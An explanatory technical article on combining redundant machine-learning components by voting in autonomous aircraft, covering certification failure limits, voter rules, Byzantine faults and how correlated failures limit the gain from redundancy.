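# Voting among redundant machine-learning components in safety-critical autonomous aircraft

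## Redundancy and safety requirements in aircraft

Redundancy in aircraft design means having more than one independent way to perform the same function. An airliner has two or more engines and several hydraulic systems, and several computers run its flight controls at the same time. Each complete path from input to output is a *channel*. When several channels do the same job, an element called a *voter* turns their outputs into one.

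Designers of autonomous aircraft would like to use voting with machine learning too. An *ML component* is a part of the aircraft system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Every such network makes errors, so a designer can run several on the same task and hope that the others outvote the one that errs. How much safety this adds depends on what aviation rules require and on why voting worked for conventional computers.

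### A network that finds the runway

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a camera to help an aircraft land itself. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in an image taken during the approach. A conventional program compares the marked corners with the known dimensions of the runway to calculate the camera's position. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and with a typical camera and approach, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

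This function can fail by giving no position (*loss of function*) or by presenting a wrong position as valid (*erroneous output*).

The aircraft's other systems can detect a loss of function. The guidance software can then switch to satellite navigation or a radio landing aid, or break off the approach and climb away. At a height of 300 metres, this takes some extra time and fuel. A few metres above the ground, the loss could be much more serious because there may be no time to switch to an alternative.

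An erroneous output prompts no such reaction. If the calculated position is 300 metres too close to the runway, an aircraft following a standard three-degree descent path will fly about 16 metres too low. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) states more generally that errors in finding the runway propagate through the later steps and could compromise the whole landing guidance system.

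Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, observe that in conventional complex systems a loss of function is generally easier to detect than an erroneous output, and they expect the same to hold for ML. A network's estimate of its own uncertainty does not solve this problem. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate a runway's corners and estimate its own uncertainty, but they warn that such a network may be highly confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data. They therefore added a separate check that rejects a set of corners if it does not fit the runway's known shape.

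A rejection of this kind turns an erroneous output into a loss of function. This is usually worthwhile, but it reduces *availability*, the share of the time for which the system gives an output marked valid. A check strict enough to catch every error would also reject many good positions.

### Severity, probability and rigour

Aviation rules do not set one safety target for every part of an aircraft. Engineers first list the ways in which each function can fail, and then classify each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The limits follow from that classification. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration for large airliners, gives a permitted probability for each class. EASA's *Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2021), the European regulator's guidance for small aircraft that take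 off vertically, such as air taxis, gives the same probabilities in its strictest category and pairs each with an *assurance level*:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, crew can no longer be relied on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
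| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Level E, below these, covers functions whose failure has no effect on safety. One function can fall into several rows. For the runway network, losing the function high on the approach might be minor or major, while an undetected erroneous output near the ground could well be catastrophic.

The strictest limit in the probability column, 10⁻⁹, is one failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly that long, so test flights cannot show that a system meets the limit. Engineers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the measured failure rates of individual parts and the ways those failures combine. The FAA treats the result as a supplement to engineering judgement.

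A system's assurance level describes how rigorously its developers guarded against mistakes in requirements, design and software. Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple device by testing it exhaustively, but a complex device has too many possible states for that. The FAA therefore accepts a disciplined development process as evidence for complex devices. It expects more rigour when the possible effects of a mistake are more severe. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for software, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that verify that code.

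Both demands are necessary because they cover different kinds of fault. A calculation based on worn bearings and broken circuits does not account for a wrong sign in the source code, which is present on every flight and does harm whenever the conditions arise in which it matters. Even the most careful development process does not stop a chip from overheating.

In the regulators' tables, the limit on failure probability and the required development assurance level can vary separately. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025), which covers higher-risk operations with uncrewed aircraft, sets the limit for catastrophic failures at 10⁻⁷ for one class of operation and 10⁻⁸ for the next, but requires level B for both. In the air-taxi guidance, a limit of 10⁻⁷ is paired with level B for a hazardous failure in the strictest category, but with level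 C for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft that carries at most one passenger.

Under a further rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is, which makes redundancy close to unavoidable for the most critical functions. Designers have to assume that any one element can fail on any flight. The FAA also counts as a single failure any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of each other, for instance because they share a *common cause*. If two computers run on one power supply and it fails, the loss of both therefore counts as a single failure. The rules also permit a lower assurance level for the individual members of some redundant designs, which matters a great deal for ML.

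### Voting in conventional flight controls

Simple arithmetic explains the appeal of voting. Suppose that a flight computer breaks down with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in each hour. Alone, it misses the catastrophic limit by a factor of 10,000. Now let three such computers run in parallel with a voter that follows the majority. The arrangement fails only if at least two computers fail in the same hour. There are three possible pairs, so for small *p* the probability is about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. (This leaves out the voter itself, which must be simple and reliable enough not to spoil the result.)

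The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the computers fail independently. This is often a fair assumption for random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint, because a crack in one computer does not cause a crack in another. Identical copies can therefore mask each other's hardware faults, but they cannot mask a design fault they all share. If all three computers contain the same programming mistake, and the conditions that trigger it occur once in a million hours, all three go wrong together and the voter cannot detect the error because their outputs agree. The simultaneous failure rate is then 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit, and a fourth or fifth copy would not reduce it.

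The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, shows how designers dealt with both kinds of fault. It is a fly-by-wire airliner, meaning that computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. *A Decentralized Voting and Monitoring Flight Control Actuation System for eVTOL Aircraft* (He, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of its three primary flight computer channels monitors and votes on the output signals, comparing several sources to find the value most likely to be correct. A common method is to take the middle value, which *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions* (Yeh, 2007) applies to fly-by-wire commands. If three computers command rudder angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 14 degrees, the voter passes on 2.1 and rejects the 14, since a single extreme value can't be the middle of three.

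Engineers guard against design faults with *dissimilarity*, meaning deliberate differences between or within channels. Yeh's 2003 patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, describes at least three flight computer channels, each containing two parallel computing paths, or *lanes*. The two lanes use different processors, and different compilers translate their programs into machine code. A flaw in one type of processor should therefore show up as a disagreement between the lanes. The disagreement does not reveal which lane is right, so the computer stops giving commands instead of giving wrong ones, which Yeh calls "fail-passive" behavior. If every channel has the same flaw, the likely outcome is a loss of function, which is still better than a wrong command that every channel supports.

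A system needs at least a third dissimilar lane to keep working after such a flaw. He and colleagues built an actuator, the device that moves a control surface, for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. Its control electronics have three lanes that run at the same time, each with a microprocessor from a different producer. A simple digital voter follows the majority and lets one lane at a time command the motors, while the others act as monitors. The actuator has two motor channels of the same type behind the voter, each with its own power supply. The team tested a prototype by connecting the real hardware to a simulation.

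The processors in this actuator, where a hidden design flaw is a serious concern, are dissimilar, but the motors are not. He and colleagues allow the dissimilar processors to run the same control algorithm. Using three different chips protects against a fault in one type of chip, but if the algorithm is wrong, all three will make the same error, and only a rigorous development process protects against that.

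### Why a neural network fits badly

A neural network's errors are much more like design faults than broken solder joints. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) considers networks that do not change in flight and always produce the same output for the same input. If low sun on wet concrete leads such a network to mark the wrong corners, it will do so every time it receives that image. Three copies given that image will all mark the same wrong corners, so the voter will detect no disagreement.

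Unlike a bearing, the network has no failure rate of its own, because its errors depend on its input and therefore on the conditions the aircraft meets. Engineers therefore begin with the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work, such as weather, light, distance and airport. Durand and colleagues also ask for the expected proportion of each condition, because these proportions affect the overall failure probability. For example, a hypothetical network might fail on one approach in 100,000 in ordinary light and one in 100 in low sun. If low sun accounts for 1% of approaches, the overall failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If it accounts for 5%, the same network's failure probability is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times as high.

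Neural networks also complicate development assurance. DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to code, and Durand and colleagues explain why this does not work for a neural network, which may have millions of parameters. Training sets their values automatically, and no single value corresponds to a requirement such as "find the left edge of the runway". An inspector can read every line of the program that runs the network and learn almost nothing about which images will cause it to fail.

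Researchers disagree about what should replace traceability. Durand and colleagues think certification does not require understanding a network's inner layers. They propose to judge the network by its measured performance across the operational design domain, with conventional monitors around it. Valentin and colleagues (2026) object that good results on a finite set of test images may be weak evidence of how the network will perform on others. It is hard to tell from such results whether a network has learned what a runway looks like or has picked up an accidental feature of the data, so they also want evidence about its internal workings. Their objection is strong at the strictest failure-rate limits, where no feasible number of tests is enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours of representative operation, even if no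 failures occur.

There is also no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rate of an ML component. Fenn and colleagues reported this in 2023, along with the lack of an agreed way to demonstrate that such a component had reached a given assurance level. They knew of one group that claimed to have determined failure rates for an aviation application but had withheld its explanation of the method. Later documents suggest that this has not changed. EASA excluded machine learning from its 2025 guidance on uncrewed aircraft and advised applicants who want to use it to contact the agency early. In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues still described how to provide assurance evidence for neural networks as an open technical problem.

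Designers have two main responses. They can combine several ML components and vote, accepting that each one is imperfect and trying to make them fail on different inputs. Or they can substantiate a guarantee about a single component, in the form of a *contract* that states what the component will do as long as certain assumptions hold. The FAA lists both redundancy and the built-in quality of parts among its principles of fail-safe design, and considers any one principle seldom adequate alone. Under the single-failure rule, designers must assume that a lone network can fail even if it has a guarantee, and three networks satisfy the rule only if someone can show that they do not fail together.

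## How a voter combines the outputs of several models

Suppose three neural networks estimate an aircraft's position relative to the runway. The voter must first align the estimates in time, match those that refer to the same runway, and check whether they are close enough to count as agreeing. It then chooses or calculates one position for the guidance software and marks it valid or invalid. Conventional flight computers need most of these steps too, but ML components make them harder.

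### Aligning outputs and setting a tolerance

Comparing outputs was easy on the Space Shuttle. According to the NASA contractor United Space Alliance (2007), its design assumed that identical computers given identical inputs and instructions would compute identical outputs. Any difference therefore indicated a fault, provided that the computers were tightly synchronised. Three copies of one network would also match exactly, but they would all make the same errors. Networks that differ enough to be worth combining give slightly different answers to almost every image, so the voter needs a *tolerance*, a difference small enough to ignore.

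Outputs can also differ because the models use data from different moments. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so if one model's image is a tenth of a second older than another's, their estimates of the distance to the runway will differ by 7 metres even if both are correct. The voter has to compare outputs based on data from the same moment, or use the aircraft's known speed to update the older one. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025), an untested proposal for combining AI modules, suggests running the modules in lock-step. Each module processes the same input, then waits for the vote before starting on the next. This makes the outputs directly comparable, but limits every module to the speed of the slowest.

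For conventional sensors, the voter's tolerance can be calculated from the maximum error of a healthy sensor. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) presents an avionics voter for redundant measuring units and assumes that a healthy unit's reading is always within δ of the true value. Two healthy units can err in opposite directions, so the voter has to allow their readings to differ by up to 2δ.

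However, a unit can be wrong by as much as 3δ without anyone being able to tell. Suppose δ is 1 metre and the true value is 0. Two healthy units read 1 and a faulty one reads 3. No two readings differ by more than 2, so all three pass. The voter would receive the same readings if the true value were 2 and every unit were healthy, so no rule can distinguish the two cases. AP and colleagues used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that their voter meets 16 requirements, including that it identifies faults as well as these limits allow.

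A neural network has no such δ. Most of its errors may be small, but nothing rules out a very large one. The error in metres that corresponds to a given error in pixels also grows with distance, so a single tolerance in metres would be too strict far away or too loose near the ground.

Whatever the scale, a tighter tolerance misses fewer errors but reduces availability, because it rejects more good answers. If the answers of two good models differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a tolerance of 2 metres rejects about 4.6% of their good pairs. A tolerance of 3 metres rejects only 0.27% but lets larger errors through. At ten images a second, a 0.27% rejection rate still causes a false alarm about every 37 seconds, if the differences are independent from one image to the next.

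*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found this choice critical when it used disagreement among several networks to predict failures of a camera-based controller on a runway. The disagreement did not accurately predict failures of the whole system. One reason may be that disagreement measures uncertainty about the image, whereas the danger also depends on the aircraft's position and on how the rest of the system responds to the error. The paper also suggests that the planning software can tolerate some vision errors.

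### Rules for combining numbers

With two channels, the voter is a comparator, which can detect an error but not mask it. If the outputs are *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the tolerance is τ, they agree when |*x*₁ − *x*₂| ≤ τ, and the comparator passes on one of them or their midpoint. Otherwise it reports that there is no valid output, as the paired lanes in Yeh's flight computers do.

A third channel makes masking possible. Suppose three models estimate the aircraft's lateral offset, its sideways distance from the runway's centreline, as 2.1, 2.4 and 9.0 metres, and the first two are about right. The median, or middle value, is 2.4 metres. The mean is (2.1 + 2.4 + 9.0) / 3 = 4.5 metres, which is not close to any of the three estimates. A single bad value can shift the mean by any amount. But if any two of the three estimates are within a metre of the truth, the median is too, because it lies between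 those two or equals one of them.

*Adaptive Fault Masking With Incoherence Scoring* (2008) describes a majority rule for numbers that finds the largest group of outputs that all lie within a threshold of each other, then outputs the most central member. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant for three sensors. If exactly one pair agrees, the voter outputs that pair's midpoint, here 2.25 metres. If all three agree, it outputs their mean.

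The voter was tested on a simulated airliner commanded to change height at 2.5 metres per second while its vertical-speed and airspeed sensors became noisy or drifted towards zero. With single sensors, even a slow drift kept the aircraft from settling within 5% of the target speed in the required 10 seconds. With triplicated sensors and one faulty unit in each group of three, the aircraft met all four performance requirements. The voter fails if a second unit in the same group becomes faulty.

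The rule has two weaknesses that would matter for ML. First, when all three sensors disagree, it also outputs the mean, as a fallback. Offsets of 2, 30 and 61 metres would produce 31 metres, and nothing in the formula would mark that number as invalid. Second, the formula doesn't cover the case where exactly two of the three pairs agree. With a tolerance of 1 metre, 2.0 agrees with 2.8 and 2.8 agrees with 3.6, but 2.0 doesn't agree with 3.6. The designer has to specify a sensible output for this case, such as the median.

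None of these rules helps if most of the models make the same error. Many airports have parallel runways, and two models may pick the wrong one and report offsets of 60.2 and 60.5 metres while the third correctly reports 2.3. The median (60.2) and the midpoint of the agreeing pair (60.35) are then both wrong, and a voter that rejects outliers will reject the only correct estimate. The tolerance doesn't catch the error, because the two wrong estimates differ by only 0.3 metres. How often this happens depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

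Information from outside the vote, such as a satellite position and a map of the airport, could reveal that the networks have picked the wrong runway. The designer can also try to exclude situations where this could happen. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an operational design domain for runway detection in which the aircraft is inside only one runway's approach cone, the space from which a normal landing begins. This determines which runway is correct, but a second runway could still appear in the image and a network could pick it.

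### Marking the output valid or invalid

A function can continue after a single disagreement. When the unit in use has a fault, AP and colleagues' voter repeats the last good output and attaches that output's age. If the fault lasts for a set number of consecutive cycles, the *persistence limit*, the voter isolates that unit permanently and switches to another.

The output also carries one of three labels. "Valid" means the voter has a healthy unit to rely on, although the reading may be a few cycles old. "Unidentifiable" means the voter has just isolated the unit it was using and can't confirm that any of the others is healthy, which can happen when four units split two against two. The voter then keeps repeating the old output for a while in case the fault is temporary. "Not valid" means too few units remain.

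The age of a repeated output matters on a landing approach. At ten cycles a second, with a persistence limit of five cycles, a valid output can be up to 0.4 seconds old and an unidentifiable one up to 0.8 seconds old. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels 28 metres in 0.4 seconds and 56 metres in 0.8 seconds.

Permanent isolation suits a broken sensor better than a neural network, which may give wrong outputs for ten seconds in low sun and then work normally again. In the parallel-runway example, the voter would permanently isolate the one correct model and keep the two wrong ones. A designer adapting such a voter to ML would probably want a way to readmit a channel, and would need evidence other than agreement with the majority.

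### Rules for combining classes

Some models choose from a list of classes, such as "runway" and "not runway", instead of estimating a number. Under majority voting, the output is the class chosen by more than half of the models. With three models and more than two classes, each model may choose a different class, leaving no majority. Boiten (2015) points out in *Diversity and Adjudication*, a mathematical study of voting rules, that silently picking one of three different answers is a poor choice for a dependable system, since at least two of them must be wrong. The voter can instead output an explicit error value, which replaces a possibly wrong output with a loss of function.

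Voting in stages can also produce a final output that most of the models voted against. For example, a system might have three channels with three models each. In the first channel, all three models answer "runway". In each of the other two, one model answers "runway" and two answer "not runway". Five of the nine models answer "runway", but the final output is "not runway" because two of the three channels report it. Boiten compares this to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts so that a minority of voters can win.

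Weighted voting gives better models more influence. Each model *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the class with the largest total weight wins. If one model's weight is above one half, it alone determines the result of every vote.

Soft voting uses the models' scores instead of their final choices. A classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1, which designers often read as a probability. If *s*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s score for class *j*, soft voting with three models picks the class with the highest average, (*s*₁ⱼ + *s*₂ⱼ + *s*₃ⱼ) / 3. Weighted soft voting uses a weighted average.

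Majority and soft voting can give opposite results for the same image. Suppose three models score "runway" at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02, and anything above 0.5 counts as "runway". Majority voting gives "runway", by two votes to one. Soft voting averages the scores to 1.12 / 3, or about 0.37, and gives "not runway". The third score is far enough below 0.5 to outweigh the two just above it, as any third score below 0.40 would be. If the first two scores were both above 0.75, the average would stay above 0.5 whatever the third score was.

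How well soft voting works depends on how accurately the scores reflect each model's chance of being wrong. If a model is wrong only 2% of the time when it gives a score of 0.02, its confidence is useful evidence that majority voting ignores. On unfamiliar images, though, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and soft voting may give the most influence to the least reliable model.

The rules respond to failures as follows:

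| Rule | One channel wrong | Two channels wrong in the same way | All channels different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-channel comparison | Detects it, gives no output | Passes the error | Detects it, gives no output |
| Majority of three | Masks it | Passes the error | Detects it, gives no output |
| Median of three | Masks it | Passes the error | Passes the middle value, right or wrong |
| Weighted vote of three | Masks it, unless the wrong model has over half the weight | Passes the error, unless the right model has over half the weight | Passes the answer with the most weight |
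| Soft vote of three | Masks it, unless the wrong model is confident enough | Passes the error, unless the right model is confident enough | Passes the class with the highest average |

Only the comparator and the majority rule have a built-in way to give no output. For the other three, designers have to add a separate test, such as a maximum spread between the estimates or a minimum winning score.

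### A comparison on traffic signs

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) compared these rules for road vehicles in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on photographs of German traffic signs.

The weights depend on safety as well as accuracy. Each possible confusion between two signs received 0 points if it was harmless, 1 if its effects were minor and 10 if it could cause a serious accident, as when a model reads a speed limit of 30 as 80. A model's risk score is the sum of each confusion's points multiplied by its measured frequency, and the model's weight is inversely proportional to that score. In the first experiment, the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0.

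In a second experiment, the team also altered the photographs to fool the models. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one small change to the pixels in the direction that most increases a model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and is much more effective. The table shows results for about 6,300 test images, first unaltered and then under the weaker of two PGD attacks, with the 10-point confusions listed as severe errors.

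| Model or rule | Accuracy, unaltered | Severe errors, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD | Severe errors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 33 | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.34% | 20 | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.16% | 16 | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority | 97.89% | 16 | 61.74% | 338 |
| Safety-weighted | 98.16% | 16 | 60.74% | 62 |
| Soft | 98.34% | 15 | 61.85% | 66 |
| Safety-weighted soft | 98.35% | 14 | 62.20% | 48 |

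On unaltered images, majority voting was less accurate than the best single model, EfficientNetB0. The two weaker models can outvote it when it is right, and when all three disagreed, the system used the answer of AlexNet, the weakest, instead of giving no output. Safety-weighted voting exactly matched EfficientNetB0, as expected if that model again had more than half the weight. The two soft rules did slightly better, but the stronger of them classified only about 12 more images correctly than EfficientNetB0 and made two fewer severe errors, which is too small a difference to rank the rules.

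FGSM made little difference. The weaker version lowered the accuracy of majority voting from 97.89% to 97.66%. Under PGD, all four rules misclassified roughly 38% to 39% of the images, but majority voting made 338 severe errors, while safety-weighted soft voting made 48.

The gain over a single model is less certain. Gao and colleagues measure the voted system's robustness against AlexNet, which is easy to beat. Comparing it with EfficientNetB0 isn't quite fair either, because the two were probably tested on different altered images. Under PGD, safety-weighted voting scored 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.47%, but a vote that one model controls can't score higher than that model on the same images.

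### Voting on detected objects

A classifier gives one answer per image, while an object detector gives a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Two detectors may return lists of different lengths. The voter has to work out which boxes refer to the same object before it can compare the detectors' outputs.

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, put the boxes from all detectors into one list and group those of the same class using an IoU threshold of 0.5. Chains can arise here too, when one box overlaps two others that barely overlap each other. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (2023) deals with this by linking every pair of boxes whose IoU is above the threshold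 and treating a set of boxes as one object only if every box in it is linked to every other.

The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Two boxes of equal height, both 80 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 3 pixels, have an IoU of 77/83, or 0.93. If they are only 8 pixels wide, as a distant runway might be, the same offset gives 5/11, or 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the voter would treat two good detections of one runway as two different objects, each found by a single model. Lowering the threshold makes this error less likely but makes the voter more likely to merge two parallel runways into one.

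The cameras' positions matter too, because nearby objects appear in a different place in each camera's image and the boxes don't line up. Nagao and Machida also ran one detector on five simulated cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart across the front of a car, and scored the combined boxes against the objects visible from the centre camera. Mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.522 for the centre camera alone to 0.374 for all five when at least half had to agree. A distant runway would shift much less between images, but a voter should still convert detections to a common frame of reference before comparing them.

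If two detectors draw a box around a runway and a third draws none, the third has in effect voted that there is no runway there. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) observed that objects found by only one of three detectors were generally false, and discarded them. *BoardVision* (2025), a two-detector system for finding defects on computer motherboards, instead applies separate rules to decide whether to keep a box that only one detector found. On a landing approach, the right policy depends on the object. It is probably unsafe to land on a runway that only one model detects, but the aircraft may well need to react to a vehicle on the runway even if only one model detects it.

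Nagao and Machida compared three voting rules in the same driving simulator, this time with different detectors processing images from one camera. The *affirmative* rule keeps every object that any detector finds, the *consensus* rule keeps those found by at least half, and the *unanimous* rule keeps only those found by all. With three detectors, the affirmative rule had an mAP of 0.584, the consensus rule 0.560 and the unanimous rule 0.481. The best of the three detectors scored 0.588 alone, higher than any of the rules.

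Adding a fourth, fairly good detector raised the consensus score to 0.609, and adding a fifth, the weakest, lowered it to 0.559. Part of this swing may come from the "at least half" rule, which requires two votes out of three, two out of four and three out of five, so the required share is lowest with four detectors. A single score also combines missed objects and false detections, which a safety engineer most needs to tell apart. The affirmative rule should miss fewer objects, and the unanimous rule should report fewer that aren't there.

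Once the voter has accepted a group of boxes, it has to output one box. *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) describes three common methods. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it, and a softer version lowers their scores instead. Weighted boxes fusion averages the boxes, weighted by their scores. The first two methods take the position from the most confident model, while the third uses a mean, which one badly placed box can shift. For a landing system that calculates its position from the runway's corners, taking the median of each corner coordinate would be more robust when three or more models have found the runway.

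### Faults in the voter itself

If every channel feeds one voter, that voter is a single point of failure. *A Fault Tolerance Improved Majority Voter for TMR System Architectures* (2016) examined combinations of faults inside a classical digital majority voter and faults in its three inputs, and found that the output was correct in fewer than half of them. Internal faults in so simple a circuit are rare, so this result does not mean that such voters fail half the time, but the safety calculation should still include the voter. The machine-checked proof by AP and colleagues rules out many possible design mistakes, but it assumes that the hardware connecting the voter to its inputs works.

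Designers can give each channel its own voter, as on the Boeing 777, but then the voters may disagree. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* explains how this can happen even if every sensor is working properly. Some voters take the middle of three signals and also block any signal that is too far from it. Suppose the limit is 1.0, the outer signals are +0.9 and −0.9, and the middle one wavers between +0.2 and −0.2. A voter that samples the middle signal at +0.2 blocks the lower signal, which is 1.1 away. Another voter, sampling a moment later at −0.2, blocks the upper signal. The two voters now use different inputs and may later choose different outputs.

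Late outputs can divide voters in a similar way. A voter can set a deadline and count any later output as missing, but an output that arrives very close to the deadline may be in time for one voter and too late for another. NASA describes an experiment in which researchers bombarded a communication chip with heavy ions, and the damaged chip sent messages slightly too early or too late. Receivers with slightly fast clocks accepted the early messages and those with slower clocks rejected them, which split the network into two groups that stopped communicating with each other. In several runs, the whole system eventually failed.

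These are examples of a *Byzantine fault*, which Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, defines as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. In the best-known case in spaceflight, on 13 May 2008, one of a Space Shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three during fuelling. Three seconds later a second one differed from all the rest, and during troubleshooting the last two also disagreed with each other, so that no two computers agreed. None of the computers was faulty, but a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data had weakened its signal, and each computer's receiver lost the weakened parts at a different point. Airliners have had such faults too, including a series of incidents, described in a synopsis by the German research group RVS, that almost led to the grounding of a major fly-by-wire type.

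The standard defence is for the receivers to exchange what they received and then vote on it. In the classical result, tolerating *f* Byzantine faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants, so tolerating one fault takes four. Having four is not enough by itself, because the logic must also be designed for such faults. The Shuttle had four computers, but according to NASA its fault-handling logic was not correctly designed for Byzantine faults. Driscoll warns against letting channels vote each other out, because a Byzantine fault can cause healthy channels to remove one another. Driscoll considers it safer for a channel to shut itself down when its own paired computers disagree, as in Yeh's design.

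deVadoss and Artzt propose to treat unreliable AI models as Byzantine participants and apply the same rule to them. With four models, at least three would have to agree before the system acted. Their scheme would stop a faulty model from telling different receivers different things, but its protection against wrong answers depends on no more than one of the four being wrong. If three of the four networks pick the parallel runway, every receiver will get the same wrong position.

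## How shared failures limit the benefit of voting

A vote among three networks fails when two or more of them are wrong on the same input. Such a *coincident failure* can have any cause, including chance. The failure rate of a single network is not enough to calculate how often coincident failures happen, although a common method uses only that rate.

### The gain if channels fail independently

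If three channels fail independently, each with a small probability *p*, the vote fails with a probability of about 3*p*², as in the flight-computer example. The exact value is the chance that exactly two channels fail plus the chance that all three do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.1 this gives 0.028, as Boiten calculates, so voting makes failures about 3.6 times rarer. For *p* = 0.001 it gives about 3 in a million, which is more than 300 times rarer. Voting therefore helps reliable channels much more than unreliable ones. Above *p* = 0.5, voting makes failures more common. For example, if each channel fails on 60% of inputs, the vote fails on 64.8%.

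The formula counts every coincident failure as a failure of the system, so the result covers erroneous output and loss of function together.

### When some inputs are harder than others

When some inputs are harder than others, the networks' failures are not independent across all inputs, even if the networks have no flaw in common. For example, three hypothetical runway networks might each fail with probability 0.0001 on 99% of inputs and with probability 0.1 on the other 1%, which show low sun or fog. Within each group, the networks fail independently.

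| | Ordinary inputs (99%) | Low sun or fog (1%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| Vote of three fails | 3 in 100 million | 2.8 in 100 | 2.8 in 10,000 |

A single network's overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011. Applying the independence formula to each group of inputs and then combining the results gives a failure probability with voting of about 280 in a million, which is about 4 times lower. Putting the single network's overall average into the formula instead gives 3.6 in a million, which wrongly implies that voting makes failures about 300 times rarer.

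Almost all the remaining failures occur in low sun or fog. If one network has failed, there is a 91% chance that it was given such a hard input. The chance that a second network has also failed is therefore about 9%, compared with 0.11% for an input picked at random.

Five networks would reduce the failure rate to about 8.6 in 100,000. A single network used only on the ordinary inputs would do nearly as well, at 1 in 10,000, and three networks voting on those inputs would fail on only 3 in 100 million. If the aircraft can reliably recognise low sun and fog, not using the networks in those conditions would prevent more failures than adding two networks, but would reduce availability by 1%.

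### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the general case at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter combines the outputs. Its supporters hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

The model uses an imaginary population of all the programs that programmers might write for the specification. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) define the difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), as the proportion of that population that fails on *x*. "Independent development" means that each version is a separate random draw from the population.

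For one given input, two versions then fail together with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between them. The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. A variance is never negative, so on average a pair of versions cannot do better than this prediction, and it does equally well only if every input is equally difficult. In the runway example, the squared mean is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 80 times as large.

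Low failure rates do not show that components fail independently, because how often they fail together also depends on how unevenly their failures are spread across the inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under two equally likely conditions, which stand for a hard and an easy set of inputs. If each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other, both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

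The effect grows when failures are rare and concentrated. In another of their examples, no program fails on 98.98% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the others. A single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Majority voting would need 17 versions to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, while the independence formula predicts 5. They chose these failure proportions for illustration, since nobody had measured real ones.

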